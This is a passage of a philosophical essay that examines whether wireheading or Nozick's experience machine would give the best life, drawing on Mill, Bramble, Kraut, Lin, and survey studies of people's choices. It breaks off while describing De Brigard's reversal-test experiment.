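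The best human evidence for electrically induced bliss comes from the insula, a fold of cortex on each side of the brain. In *Induction of ecstatic phenomena via insular direct electrical stimulation*, Picard, Mulatti and colleagues describe three patients who entered ecstatic states when doctors stimulated the insula before epilepsy surgery. None of them had the rare kind of epilepsy in which seizures bring ecstasy, and the researchers knew of only two earlier cases like theirs. Stimulating the insula can also bring on depression. In *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation*, seven electrode contacts did so, and three of them were in the insula. Brief episodes of ecstasy in five patients are enough to show that current can produce great pleasure, but not that the pleasure would last a year.

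Other recent work suggests that stimulation produces something weaker than bliss. In *Microstimulation of the human dopaminergic midbrain causally reshapes value-based decision-making and happiness*, Yebra, Courellis and colleagues asked patients who were awake during surgery for Parkinson's disease to gamble and rate their happiness as they went along. Stimulating the midbrain exaggerated the rises and falls in happiness that followed the outcomes of the bets, but did not lift happiness steadily. Someone with an implant that had this effect would still depend on events for pleasure, unlike the bare wirehead.

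Some implants clearly relieve suffering. Kringelbach has seen dramatic relief in patients with chronic pain when the current comes on. A hedonist counts that as a real gain, since a year that goes from −40 units to 0 is 40 units better, but it is still well short of a year at 100. De Quevedo (2025) notes in *Understanding the Brain's Reward System in Deep Brain Stimulation for Depression* that deep brain stimulation is also promising for depression but still experimental.

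We therefore have no good grounds for thinking that a person with a present-day electrode leads the most pleasant life available, and a hedonist can consistently accept this. The argument for ranking wireheading first, though, was about how much pleasure direct causes could produce, and the insula cases and the hotspots make it more likely that they could produce a great deal. The case for hedonium doesn't depend on intense pleasure either, since a large number of wireheads could make up for the faintness of each one's pleasure. But wireheads that felt only craving would add no pleasure, however many there were.

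### Mill's higher pleasures

Even if someone built a device that gave the wirehead strong, lasting pleasure without craving, some hedonists would still deny that this is the best life, because they do not think a life's value is simply the sum of its pleasures.

Critics called the philosophy of pleasure "a doctrine worthy only of swine", since pigs can enjoy themselves too. John Stuart Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that pleasures differ in quality as well as in quantity. He held that one pleasure is higher than another if all or almost all of the people who know both prefer it, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other. Mill expected the pleasures of intellect, imagination and moral feeling to pass this test. If he was right, and the wirehead has only the lower kind, then no amount of extra stimulation can make up the difference.

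Critics have long replied with a dilemma. If the judges prefer philosophy because it is more pleasant, then higher quality is just a greater quantity of pleasure, and Bentham could have said the same. If they prefer it because it is nobler, then something other than pleasure makes the life better.

Wireheading creates a further problem for Mill's test. Only someone who has tried the stimulation qualifies as a judge, but trying it may change what that person wants. The woman with the thalamic electrode knew both family life and stimulation. She chose stimulation all day, yet begged for help in giving it up. Mill's test treats judges' choices as evidence of which pleasure is better, and a device that produces wanting without liking makes that evidence unreliable.

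### Porky, and pleasures that add nothing

Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, tries to reach something like Mill's conclusion without appealing to nobility. The test case is Fred Feldman's character Porky, a man who spends his whole life in a pigsty having sex with the pigs, and greatly enjoys it. He has no friends or interesting knowledge, but he also has no injuries, diseases, loneliness or boredom. He is much like a wirehead, except that his pleasure comes from activity rather than direct stimulation of his brain. Most people would not say that his life goes well, however long it lasts.

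Heathwood accepts that Porky is well off. He thinks we notice that Porky's life lacks dignity, virtue and achievement, and mistake these failings for a lack of well-being. Bramble finds this very hard to accept, and offers two reasons why a hedonist can rank Porky's life low.

One of Bramble's arguments is that Porky's pleasures are less pleasurable than they look. A pleasure can be intense in the sense that it is hard to miss or in the sense that it is highly pleasurable, and we tend to confuse the two. Bodily pleasures come on suddenly, have a location and benefit from attention. The pleasures of love, learning and art build up slowly, spread through the whole of experience and require us to attend to something else, such as a friend or a novel. We may therefore notice only a small part of them. In support, Bramble cites philosophers who argue that we often misjudge our own feelings. Daniel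 Haybron, for instance, describes someone who has stopped noticing a refrigerator's whine and realizes how unpleasant it was only when it stops.

The refrigerator example shows that feelings can escape our notice, but not that the unnoticed pleasure in love or learning is large, which Bramble admits is a matter of plausibility. Even if it is large, that casts more doubt on how much pleasure Porky has than on how much the wirehead has. A wirehead's pleasure need not be located in the body or come on suddenly. A device could raise it slowly until it filled the wirehead's whole experience, and by Bramble's own criteria we should then expect to underestimate it. If love turns out to involve the most pleasurable state a brain can be in, the device should copy that state.

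Bramble's other, more radical reason is that a purely repeated pleasure, one that brings nothing qualitatively new into a person's life, adds nothing in itself to how well that life goes as a whole. Learning algebra feels different from learning to ride a bicycle, and each friendship has its own pleasures, but Porky's pleasures soon become repetitive.

Heathwood objects that Porky's life could be varied too. Porky could move to new farms with new scenery, find other animal partners, and add drugs and bondage equipment. Bramble replies that these would mostly be new sources of the same pleasures. Porky does not love the pigs as individuals or look at the scenery as an aesthete would, so changing them would make little difference to what he feels.

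Bramble softens the harsh-sounding claim that a hundredth morning coffee is worth nothing to the person who savours it. Bramble argues that many pleasures that seem repeated include something new, such as a different café or topic of conversation. Pleasures that really are repeated can still refresh us and keep us going until the next new one, like "oil for our joints". Bramble also accepts that variety prevents boredom, but thinks variety would matter even for someone who never got bored.

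Bramble gives no formula for adding different kinds of pleasure together, but a simple one would count each kind once, at the highest degree it ever reaches. A wirehead whose single pleasure reaches 100 would then score 100, whether the current runs for a minute or for fifty years. An ordinary person with 40 kinds of pleasure that reach 5 on average would score 200. Bentham's way of counting reverses this ranking, giving the wirehead 5,000 units over fifty years and the ordinary person 500.

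This result comes with a serious problem, because Bramble treats pain in the same way. On his theory, one life is worse than another in some respect only if it contains a kind of pleasure to a lesser degree, or a kind of pain to a greater degree. Suppose two women suffer exactly the same migraine, one of them once and the other every week for thirty years. If the repeated attacks deprive the second woman of nothing else, the theory implies that she is no worse off. Bramble could reply that in practice they would deprive her of a good deal, but surely even in the thirtieth year the migraines are bad mainly because they hurt.

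The discount also doesn't help much with hedonium, because it applies only within a life, and a pleasure one person has already felt is still new to the next. Someone who combined Bramble's view with hedonism about value would have an excellent reason to make a long succession of minds that each last a minute, even though they would have no reason to keep one wirehead going for a century. To avoid this conclusion, the hedonist would have to say that a person's pleasure counts for less because somebody else has already had one like it.

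### The oyster that lives for ever

Discounting repetition is one of several ways to avoid ranking a dull life above a richer one just because it is longer. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, discusses an "oyster-like" creature imagined by the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, with very little consciousness and a very slight excess of pleasure over pain. McTaggart held that if the creature lived long enough, its life would be better than any human life, however rich in love, knowledge and virtue. If, for illustration, the creature had a thousandth of a unit of net pleasure a year, and a person had 10 units a year for 90 years, the creature would match the person's total after 900,000 years.

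Kraut considers four ways the reasoning might go wrong. The oyster has no idea of itself as lasting through time, so perhaps its good moments never add up to a good life. Perhaps its pleasure stops being good for it after a while. Perhaps each further stretch adds value, but less and less, so that the total approaches a limit. Or perhaps human goods belong to a higher order, so that enough of them are better than any amount of the oyster's.

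These arguments may apply less well to the wirehead, whose pleasure is intense, than to the oyster, whose pleasure is faint. The point about self-conception may apply to a bare wirehead, who has no beliefs about the world, but not to an informed wirehead, who knows that yesterday was blissful too. The argument from diminishing value works only if the value falls quickly. If each year of bliss is worth nine-tenths of the one before, the total approaches 100 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1,000 units, which is more than the 900 units of an ordinary life. For the ordinary life to remain more valuable, the value of the bliss would have to fall by more than a ninth every year, and ordinary pleasures would have to keep their full value.

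Kraut prefers the idea of higher and lower orders. He says that a student who writes many C papers is still not as good as one who writes fewer A papers. He thinks there is no need to explain why no quantity of mild pleasure could outweigh the human goods, because our experience of both makes it self-evident. This will not persuade McTaggart, who knew both as well as anyone. It also applies poorly to the wirehead, because Kraut can say that he knows what a mildly pleasant taste is like, but none of us knows what the wirehead's 100 units a year is like.

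Kraut thinks that well-being consists entirely of good experience, but he is not a hedonist, because he thinks pleasure is only one ingredient of good experience. Someone at a concert who felt the pleasure without hearing the orchestra would be badly disappointed. On this view, the bare wirehead has pleasure but lacks the other ingredients. Kraut imagines a three-year-old who enters an experience machine to taste chocolate cake without interruption. She comes out at five to choose her next two years and, knowing nothing better, chooses cake again. Her life is going badly because it is so narrow, not because the cake is an illusion. A child who ate real cake day and night without ill effects would be missing just as much.

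### Whether valuing variety is still hedonism

Bramble wants to say something similar about narrow lives while keeping pleasure as the only good. He sees no reason why a hedonist must value each pleasure in proportion to how pleasurable it is, so a hedonist can value the first cup of coffee above an equally pleasant hundredth. On his definition, a theory is hedonistic if any two beings with the same pleasures and pains must be equally well off. How varied someone's pleasures are depends only on which pleasures they have, so a theory that values variety in pleasures can still be hedonistic.

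But this test is easy to pass. Bramble admits that even the view that pain is good and pleasure bad would pass, unless we added a clause to exclude it. The older idea behind hedonism was that pleasures are good because of how they feel. If the hundredth cup feels exactly like the first, how they feel cannot explain why only the first is worth having. The explanation has to mention what the drinker felt years ago. So variety seems to explain something that pleasantness cannot, and a critic could reasonably call Bramble's theory a pluralism of pleasure and variety.

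For Bramble, the pleasurable feeling itself has to be new. Brain scans suggest that food, sex, music and friendship all draw on largely overlapping circuits, which Berridge and Kringelbach call a "common currency", though they caution that scans may miss finer differences. If pleasantness is much the same everywhere, and only the tastes, sounds and people that come with it differ, an ordinary life contains far fewer new pleasures than Bramble supposes. Kraut could still count the sounds and the people as part of what makes the experience good, because he does not claim that pleasure is all that matters.

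Bramble's view is still a mental-state theory. Bramble faults the wirehead's experiences for being monotonous, and a better machine could vary them without giving the wirehead any true beliefs about the world.

### Whether a machine could supply love

The user of an experience machine could fall in love, learn algebra, hear unfamiliar music and make new friends, all within the illusion, and never have quite the same pleasure twice. Discounting repeated pleasures would not lower the value of this life. If the machine offers more variety than reality does, the discount would raise the life's value relative to a real one.

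Bramble answers that such a machine might be impossible. People who do not love us eventually get something wrong. They are too impatient or too patient, miss the moment for a joke, or bore us, and over the years this affects how we feel even if we never work out why. Bramble's example is Truman Burbank in the film *The Truman Show*, who has lived since birth among actors without knowing it. The actors are excellent, but Truman is miserable, and he is drawn at once to the one woman on the set who has real affection for him. Nobody in Nozick's machine loves the user, so perhaps nobody there could behave in the ways that produce the full pleasures of love. If these pleasures are as intense and varied as Bramble thinks, no other pleasures could make up for losing them.

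As evidence, Bramble points out that many people would happily enter a machine with their friends, or would enter alone if they had no friends to leave. If contact with reality as such were what mattered, it would be strange for friends, who are only one part of reality, to matter so much. This is a fair point against people who value contact with reality as such. It does not favour Bramble's view over the view that friendship is good in itself, since someone who held that view would also want to bring their friends.

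The obvious objection is that Bramble has changed the example. Nozick's machine can give its users any experience they might desire, including the experience of loving someone and being loved in return, so anyone who denies this is rejecting the thought experiment. Bramble replies that we can stipulate such a machine but have no clear idea how it would work out what a loving partner would do. Bramble thinks that if it could work this out, plugging in would be best, and that our reluctance to agree is very weak evidence against this until we can imagine how the machine does it.

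Bramble describes a clearer case, the Same-Experiences Machine. Assuming that the universe is deterministic, the machine calculates everything that would have happened to you if you had stayed outside, then gives you exactly the experiences you would have had. In this case, the source of the pleasures of love is clear. Bramble thinks that entering this machine would make you no worse off than staying out, though he accepts that some readers will disagree.

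This example counts against Bramble's main reply, because it shows that you could have the pleasures of love without anyone loving you, so long as something could put your brain through the right states. The machine could record the brain of someone whose partner really does love them and reproduce those states in the user, without having to work out how a lover behaves. In a footnote, Bramble doubts that anyone could copy a whole life this way, because the experience of choosing freely may resist duplication. That would be a limit on the machinery, and if engineers overcame it, Bramble's hedonism would rank life in the varied machine above ordinary life, for much the same reason that Bentham's hedonism ranks the bare wirehead's life above ordinary life.

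## The experience-machine argument, premise by premise

Many philosophers think that a theory must be false if it ranks life in such a machine above ordinary life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Dan Weijers compiled a non-exhaustive list of 28 scholars who had written that the thought experiment refutes hedonism about well-being. But philosophers have used the machine in several arguments, and some are much stronger than others.

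### The machine in 1974 and 1989

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain through electrodes so that you seem to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book while you float in a tank. If you run out of ideas, you can choose from a large library of experiences based on other people's lives.

In the 1974 text, Nozick already asks whether you should plug into the machine "for life", although commentators sometimes say that people enter the 1974 machine for two years and only the 1989 machine for life. Two years is the length of each programme. When one ends, you spend ten minutes or ten hours outside the tank choosing the next. These breaks complicate the argument, because you would keep finding out that your marriage and your novel were illusions. Some people who refused the machine in a survey by Weijers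 said that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a reason a hedonist can accept. The version in Nozick's *The Examined Life* (1989) doesn't need the breaks, because you can programme the rest of your life at once, and after entering you never remember having done so.

Nozick also tries to rule out other irrelevant reasons for refusing. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside and help. In the 1989 version, the machines come from "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy", which is meant to remove worries about who runs them. A random device can make life inside unpredictable. Nozick sets aside the questions of how you know you are not already in a machine and whether the machine's world counts as real.

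The 1989 text makes it clearer that the question is whether a life plugged into the machine would be the best possible life, or tie for best. Hawkins thinks readers often miss this and take Nozick to mean that nobody should ever plug in. Hawkins's students object that the machine might be a good option for a homeless orphan with little hope of anything better. Pluralists can agree, because they think happiness is one of the things that make a life good. To reject hedonism, they need only deny that the machine offers the best life there is.

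### Nozick's reasons for staying out

Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug in. First, we want to write the novel or make the friend, not just seem to, and often we want the experience only because we want to do the thing. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor cruel. Third, the machine confines us to a world that people have made, and many of us want to be open to contact with something deeper. Nozick thinks this explains why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as ways to reach a deeper reality.

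Nozick then imagines other machines that supply some of what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever sort of person you would like to be. Nozick is sure that nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine, so he concludes that something matters besides our experiences and our characters. A result machine would bring about in the world any result that you would have produced yourself. Nozick is still dissatisfied, and suggests that all these machines disturb us because they live our lives for us.

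The claim about the blob is the easiest to resist. It is plausible if the machine scripts your decisions in advance, but Bramble (2016) points out in *The Experience Machine* that a machine could improve the options that seem open to you and let you choose among them. Someone who ran into an imaginary burning house to save an imaginary child would then have shown real courage. The desire to do things is harder to satisfy this way, because the rescue never took place.

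### Two premises

Bramble reduces Nozick's objection to two premises. The first is that plugging into the experience machine would not be best for a person, and the second is that hedonism entails that it would be. If both are true, hedonism is false.

Some hedonists could deny the entailment by arguing that the machine would kill you. To make you forget that you had plugged in, it would have to tamper with your memory, and the person who woke up in the illusion might be somebody else. Bramble replies that if someone plugged you in while you slept, you would have no decision to forget, yet being in the machine would still not seem best for you. Bramble's own doubt that a machine could supply the pleasures of love would also block the entailment, but it contradicts Nozick's stipulations. A hedonist who accepts those stipulations will therefore find it difficult to deny the entailment without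 changing the theory, for instance by giving less weight to pleasure taken in things that are not true.

The remaining premise is that plugging in would not be best. Bramble thinks that Nozick offers no argument for it and expects readers to find it intuitive. On this reading, Nozick asks "Would you plug in?" only to prompt the intuition. Fred Feldman doubts that the 1974 text contains this objection at all. In it, Nozick says a good deal about what "matters to us" and nothing about well-being, and he closes by discussing whether felt experience is all that limits what we may do to animals. In 1989, however, he says outright that whether to plug in is a question of value.

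### From what people value to what is valuable

One way to support the premise is to appeal to what people value. On this argument, if the vast majority of reasonable people value reality as well as pleasure, then reality is good for us in itself. The vast majority do value both, the argument continues, so hedonism is false. The first claim is weak because people can be wrong about what is good for them, even when nearly all of them agree. Without some further reason to trust their values, the fact that they care about something does not establish that it is worth caring about.

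It is also hard to tell from a refusal what a person thinks is good for them. Hawkins would refuse the machine because she would never learn what became of the people she loves, and an assurance that they would be all right would be little comfort. She tends to think this knowledge is good for her, but is fairly sure she would want it even if it were not. A hedonist can therefore say that her refusal has nothing to do with her well-being. To refute this, we would have to know which of her desires concern her own good, and that would already require a theory of well-being.

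Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, objects more broadly that the thought experiment assumes that well-being consists in getting what we want. If so, it gives hedonists no reason to change their minds, and it cannot support the desire theory either, since it already assumes that theory.

Nozick had anticipated something like this objection. In 1989 he wrote that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important. On this view, our desires are evidence of what is good but don't make it good. This answers Baber, but we then need some reason to think that our desires are reliable evidence.

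### The best explanation of the refusals

Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out a more careful argument, which Weijers had developed with Vanessa Schouten. By stipulation, life in the machine feels much better than life outside. Yet even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, most reasonable people say they prefer reality. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake. The best explanation of why it matters to them in this way is that reality is good for people in itself, and if it is, hedonism is false.

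This argument treats what people value as evidence of what is valuable, without assuming that they are always right, and concludes only that rejecting hedonism is reasonable. But a rival explanation could defeat either of its two inferences. People might refuse to enter the machine because they prefer whatever situation they are already in, because they cannot help imagining that it will break down, or because they still feel that they ought to look after their families. Their refusals would then not show that they value reality for its own sake. And if they do value it for its own sake, they might do so only because the habit was useful to their ancestors.

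Bramble thinks we can avoid the doubts about people's motives by not asking anyone to choose. Instead, we can ask whether it was best for a stranger to have spent a life in the machine, given that nothing ever went wrong. Bramble reports that most people still answer no. This deals with the fear of a breakdown, but it does not show that the intuition is reliable, because something else that puts us off the machine could also affect what we think about a stranger.

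Another limitation of asking people to trade pleasure for reality is that even if everyone plugged in, that would not show that everyone was a hedonist. Geist (2024), in *Is The Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, notes that someone who rejects hedonism may still choose the machine if it offers enough pleasure. In our invented example, an ordinary life has 10 units of pleasure and 10 of knowledge a year, and the machine life has 30 and 1. A pluralist who counts a unit of knowledge as worth two units of pleasure scores the ordinary life at 10 + 20 = 30 and the machine life at 30 + 2 = 32, and so plugs in. A pluralist who counts it as worth three scores them at 40 and 33, and stays out.

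### Two lives that feel the same

Comparing lives with the same amount of pleasure avoids this problem. In Roger Crisp's version, which Hawkins retells with details of her own, Molly and Polly are twins. Molly lives happily in the real world and dies content at 100. Scientists take Polly away just after birth and connect her to a machine that gives her experiences exactly like Molly's, and she also dies content at 100. Nobody in the story decides whether to plug in, and we don't have to imagine giving up a life we have already begun. We only have to ask whether Molly's life was better for her than Polly's was for Polly.

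Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, argues that this is the best way to use the thought experiment. Suppose that A and B have lives that feel identical, but B's takes place in a machine, and nobody outside cares about B or depends on B. Then:

1. A is higher in well-being than B.
2. If hedonism is true, A is not higher in well-being than B.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

The second premise follows from hedonism in its usual form, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the first. A hedonist may object that the first premise assumes hedonism is false. Lin answers that in any valid argument, the premises can't all be true unless the conclusion is true. The first premise is fair to use if someone could have a reason to accept it before deciding whether hedonism is true, and an intuition about the two lives could be such a reason. Lin concludes that the experience machine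 gives us some reason to reject hedonism but does not decisively rule it out.

Shelly Kagan had already used a similar comparison without a machine. Two businessmen die believing they had loving wives, adoring children, successful businesses and the respect of their communities. One was right, but the other's wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had been stealing from the firm, which was about to go bankrupt. The two men felt the same throughout their lives, yet most people think the deceived man had the worse life.

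Kagan's case is more believable than one involving a tank, but it includes a wrong that Lin's case does not need. The people around the second businessman are exploiting him, and we may be reacting to their bad behavior. The story of the twins has a little of the same problem, since somebody abducts Polly. It would be better to suppose she was connected by accident.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise the related worry that a person in the real world does good for others, unlike a person in a machine. If Molly writes a novel that thousands of people enjoy, we may rate her life higher for moral reasons and mistake this for a judgment about what was good for her. We can check this by adapting Nozick's result machine. Suppose that whenever Polly seems to write a chapter, the machine produces the same chapter in the real world, so readers get the same book from either twin. If Molly's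 life still seems better for her, her usefulness to readers can't be the reason.

Philosophers disagree about how strong the intuition is in this cleaner version of the case. Pummer, in *Lopsided Lives* (2017), finds it intuitive that the real life has the higher overall score, and takes this to favour pluralism. Bramble thinks the change substantially weakens Nozick's objection, because the claim that two lives which feel identical are equally good is much more intuitive than the claim that someone halfway through life would do best to plug in. Richard Kraut thinks that an illusion does not in itself make an experience less valuable for the person who has it. Theunissen points out that, on Kraut's view, it would make no difference to the quality of your life whether your friends really cared for you, or whether anyone read the work to which you gave your best years.

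### The freebie problem

Weijers and Nicholls object that in these comparisons people can choose reality without giving up any pleasure. No reasonable person is completely certain that hedonism is true, and if there is even a small chance that reality is good in itself, you should choose the life that includes it. They call this the "freebie problem". People may therefore prefer Molly's life only as a precaution, in which case we can't infer from their preference what they think is valuable.

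Geist puts the point in terms of expected value. Let *x* be the value of the experiences that the two lives share, *y* the value of living in reality if reality counts, and *p* the probability that only experiences count. Then

expected value of the machine life = *x*

expected value of the real life = *x* + (1 − *p*)*y*.

If *y* is positive, the real life is the better choice whenever *p* is less than 1. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, makes the same point with a decision table. If reality has intrinsic value, only the real life gives you the most well-being possible. If it has none, the two lives tie, so the real life is never the worse choice.

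Our figures illustrate how the problem disappears when contact with reality means giving up some pleasure. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident in hedonism and 5 per cent confident in a theory that counts a unit of knowledge as much as a unit of pleasure. Knowledge here stands in for contact with reality, and we assume that the two theories measure value on the same scale.

| Life | Value if hedonism is true | Value if knowledge counts too | Expected value |
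|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 10 | 20 | 10.5 |
| Experience-machine life | 30 | 31 | 30.05 |
| The same life lived in reality | 30 | 40 | 30.5 |

This person should prefer an otherwise identical real life to the machine life by only 0.45 units, but the machine life to the ordinary one by almost 20. For the ordinary life to be a better bet than the machine, a unit of knowledge would have to be worth more than 44 units of pleasure under the rival theory. So caution alone probably doesn't explain why people give up a lot of pleasure for reality.

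Buscicchi adds that comparisons of this kind would count against every major theory of well-being. If two lives satisfy all desires but only one is pleasant, we prefer the pleasant one, so satisfying desires can't be all that matters. We also prefer any list of basic goods when one more plausible item is added to it. If each such preference proved that the extra item had intrinsic value, we might end up saying that everything does. W. D. Ross's comparison of two universes, one where the virtuous are happy and one where the vicious are, has the same structure, since the just universe has no less pleasure or virtue than the unjust one.

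### Choosing a life and judging it

The freebie problem is clearest when people have to choose between lives, but Lin's first premise is a judgment that one life *is* better than the other. Weijers and Nicholls say that choosing a life, preferring it and intuitively valuing it more highly are "effectively equivalent in most cases", but the difference matters here. If someone offers you a free raffle ticket, you should take it without concluding that it has won. Likewise, someone who is 95 per cent confident of hedonism should choose Molly's life over Polly's but, if asked which twin was better off, should say that they were probably equal.

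The freebie problem would not affect Lin's premise if people kept the question of which life to choose separate from the question of which life is better, but they may not. Buscicchi argues that our quick, intuitive thinking is drawn to getting more rather than less, so the safer choice could easily feel like the better life. This confusion is most likely in surveys that ask which life someone should choose and do not let people answer that the two lives are equal.

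Caution may not explain the whole intuition. Hawkins sees little value for herself in knowing how many ants live in her backyard. But she can't be certain that knowledge isn't always good in itself, so by the freebie reasoning she should prefer a life that includes the ant count. That may be right if the knowledge is free, yet few of us have any sense that knowing the number would make someone better off. Many of us do have that sense about Molly, and it is not faint, so it probably reflects more than caution about a small chance that reality matters.

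Weijers and Nicholls prefer to return to trading one good against another. They describe two people whose lives were very unlike yours. One had very positive experiences during a whole life in a machine that worked perfectly, and the other had slightly positive experiences in reality. You rate each life from 1 to 10 for how good it was for the person who lived it. If the vast majority did not rate the machine life higher, it would be reasonable to think hedonism false. This design removes the freebie, and the ratings allow for a tie. But it can miss pluralists who give reality only a modest weight, like the one who counted a unit of knowledge as two units of pleasure. Lin's comparison can detect a small weight, but a preference for reality there may come from caution instead, so neither test can replace the other.

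### Pay-offs, and the trouble for desire theories

Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that people respond to these cases by calculating what a person would gain and lose, not by having intuitions about what is basically valuable. People who value the same things can therefore disagree about a particular offer, just as two people who both like money and leisure can disagree about whether to take a job. Stevenson thinks both sides have misunderstood these responses, including Nozick's supporters, who assume that most people share an intuition against hedonism, and hedonists, who point to variants of the case in which many people choose the machine.

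This rests on the view that well-being has two sides. *Playing the Hand You're Dealt* (2018), Stevenson's master's thesis, distinguishes how things are "going" for a person, which depends on the facts, from how the person is "doing", which depends on how well they respond to their circumstances. A poker player can play a bad hand well. If well-being has both sides, people may hesitate over the machine because they have to weigh one against the other. Stevenson complains that the experiments do not let them say that they don't know.

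If Stevenson is right, counting how many people would plug in is a poor way to settle the dispute. This is a problem for Nozick, but it doesn't help hedonists much either. Someone who weighs the machine's pleasures against losing touch with reality, and decides that the pleasures matter more, still counts the loss as a reason not to plug in.

Many people who give up hedonism because of the machine turn to the desire-satisfaction theory, on which a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Most of us want real friends and real achievements, and the machine only makes us believe we have them, so on this theory it leaves us badly off. But a minority of people say they would happily plug in, and if they have no desire for contact with reality, the theory implies that plugging in would be best for them. Bramble thinks most of us find this wrong too, and feel that these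 people are making a mistake, not just about what they want. Bramble concludes that the machine is an objection to both hedonism and desire theories.

A desire theorist can reply that there is no mistake, and that the rest of us are projecting our own desires onto people who don't share them. This is reasonable, but a hedonist says much the same about Polly. Desires can also change. If a drug made you want nothing except a pleasant illusion, the desire theory would seem to imply that you should take the drug and then enter the machine. *The Desire Machine* describes an imaginary device that does the reverse of Nozick's, changing a person's desires to fit the world. A wirehead who wanted only for the current to continue would get everything they wanted, so replacing hedonism with a desire theory does not by itself rule out wireheading.

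### From illusion to wireheading

Nozick's argument is about pleasant illusion. We can compare Polly's life in the machine with the real life it imitates and ask what is missing. The bare wirehead's bliss doesn't imitate anything. If a twin had the same bliss because of a rare brain condition rather than an electrode, the twin's life would be no better, so comparing the two gives us no reason to think that the wirehead has missed anything.

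The argument applies even less well to informed wireheads, who correctly believe that a current causes their pleasure. If Polly's machine gave her the same experiences and the same belief, but she had no electrode, she would be living in an illusion and the wirehead would be in Molly's position.

Nozick's *reasons* for refusing the machine do apply to wireheads to some extent. A bare wirehead does nothing, has hardly any character and is out of touch with the world. But someone who cites these facts is claiming that a life without action or understanding is poor, however pleasant. This claim needs its own defence, because it differs from the claim that an illusion is worse than the reality it copies.

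Nozick offers the beginnings of one in 1989, without relying on the machine. He observes that most of us would prefer a life that gets steadily happier to one that gets steadily less happy, even if the total were the same. This may count against a wirehead whose pleasure never varies, but an engineer could meet the objection by starting the current low and raising it slightly each year. Nozick also describes a life of "mindless pleasures or bovine contentment", and says that we would give up some happiness for more depth. This applies directly to the bare wirehead. Hedonists can answer, as Heathwood does about Porky, that such a life lacks dignity and achievement but is still good for the one who lives it.

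This objection may concern clear thought rather than contact with reality. Hawkins recalls James Griffin's example of Sigmund Freud, who in his final illness preferred to think in torment rather than take painkillers that would dull his mind. If Freud chose well, there is more to a good life than pleasure, but everything that makes a life good might still be experience, since he was protecting his clarity of thought. A theory that valued clear thought as well as pleasure could rank the bare wirehead low without implying that anything is wrong with the experience machine, provided that its user had plenty to think about.

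## What people choose when the cases are put to them

Nozick assumed that most people would refuse the machine. The argument from the best explanation works only if he was right about that and about why they would refuse. Since 2010, several philosophers and two economists have put such cases to students and paid volunteers. The share who choose the machine ranges from under 10% to almost 90%, depending on what people must give up to enter or leave it.

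### Refusals and the reasons for them

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed four first-year classes in marketing and philosophy, giving each student one of seven versions of the experience machine story. Of the 79 students who answered Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84 per cent) preferred to live in reality. The answers of philosophy and marketing students did not differ significantly.

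This figure measures how many people would turn down one particular offer. The offer combines great pleasure with a false picture of the world, the loss of everyone the person knows and a move to an unfamiliar life, so people could refuse it because of any of these three drawbacks.

Weijers also asked the students to explain their choices. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of those who refused showed "imaginative resistance", meaning that they rejected one of the story's assumptions. Someone who worries that the machine will break down, for example, rejects the assumption that it works perfectly. Another 10 per cent showed "overactive imagination", meaning that they read things into the story. Weijers put answers that called the machine scary or unnatural in this group. According to the encyclopedia, this was unfair, since the machine's artificiality is one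 of Nozick's own reasons for staying out.

Even if we discard all these answers, about 37 of the 66 refusals remain, against 13 acceptances, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining students still choose reality. Misreading therefore can't explain most of the result, provided these students gave their real reasons. Weijers admits they may not have, because people often can't tell what caused an intuition and make up a reason afterwards.

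Some philosophers would rather not rely on students at all, because they think people trained to think about imaginary cases give better answers than people new to them. Guido Löhr tested this expertise objection in 2018 by giving several versions of the machine to philosophers and laypeople. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople showed one of the two failures of imagination. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," although the question was only about the chooser's own good. The philosophers' answers were also inconsistent across versions, only slightly less so than the laypeople's. Philosophers may even be biased, since their textbooks have long taught that one should stay out of the machine.

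### Waking up inside the machine

The explanation critics of Nozick have pressed hardest is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) reviews the evidence for it. In one experiment, students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. Only about 10 per cent accepted an offer to swap, although about half should have received the gift they liked less. In another study, two groups of electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent preferred the combination the researchers had labelled as their group's current one, and only 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

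Nozick asks readers to imagine giving up the only life they know, so the same bias could make them refuse. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed checking for this bias with a "reversal test", in which the rejected option becomes the status quo, to see whether people still reject it. Adam Kolber had already applied the idea to the experience machine in 1994, when he asked whether someone already inside would get out.

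De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked undergraduates to imagine being told that they have spent their lives in a machine because of a mix-up. The blog post *a response to experience machine (2022)* quotes the apology: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." They then choose whether to go back to their real life or stay connected and forget the conversation.

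Each of the four versions had 24 students. One gave no details of the life outside. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, the student in another version was really a prisoner in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and in a third was a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco. The fourth added only that life outside was nothing like the life the student had experienced so far.

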